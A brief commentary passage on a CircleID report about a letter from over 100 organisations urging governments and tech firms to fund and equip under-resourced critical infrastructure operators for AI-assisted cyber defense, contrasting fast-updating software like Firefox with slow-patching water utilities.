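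CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* reports that the letter also asks governments and technology companies to give under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure money, tools, access to models and practical help. This request makes sense whichever side gains more overall. Firefox can send its users an update every week, but a water utility that needs months to test a patch benefits little when AI makes fixes easier to write, and it still faces attacks that are easier to carry out.
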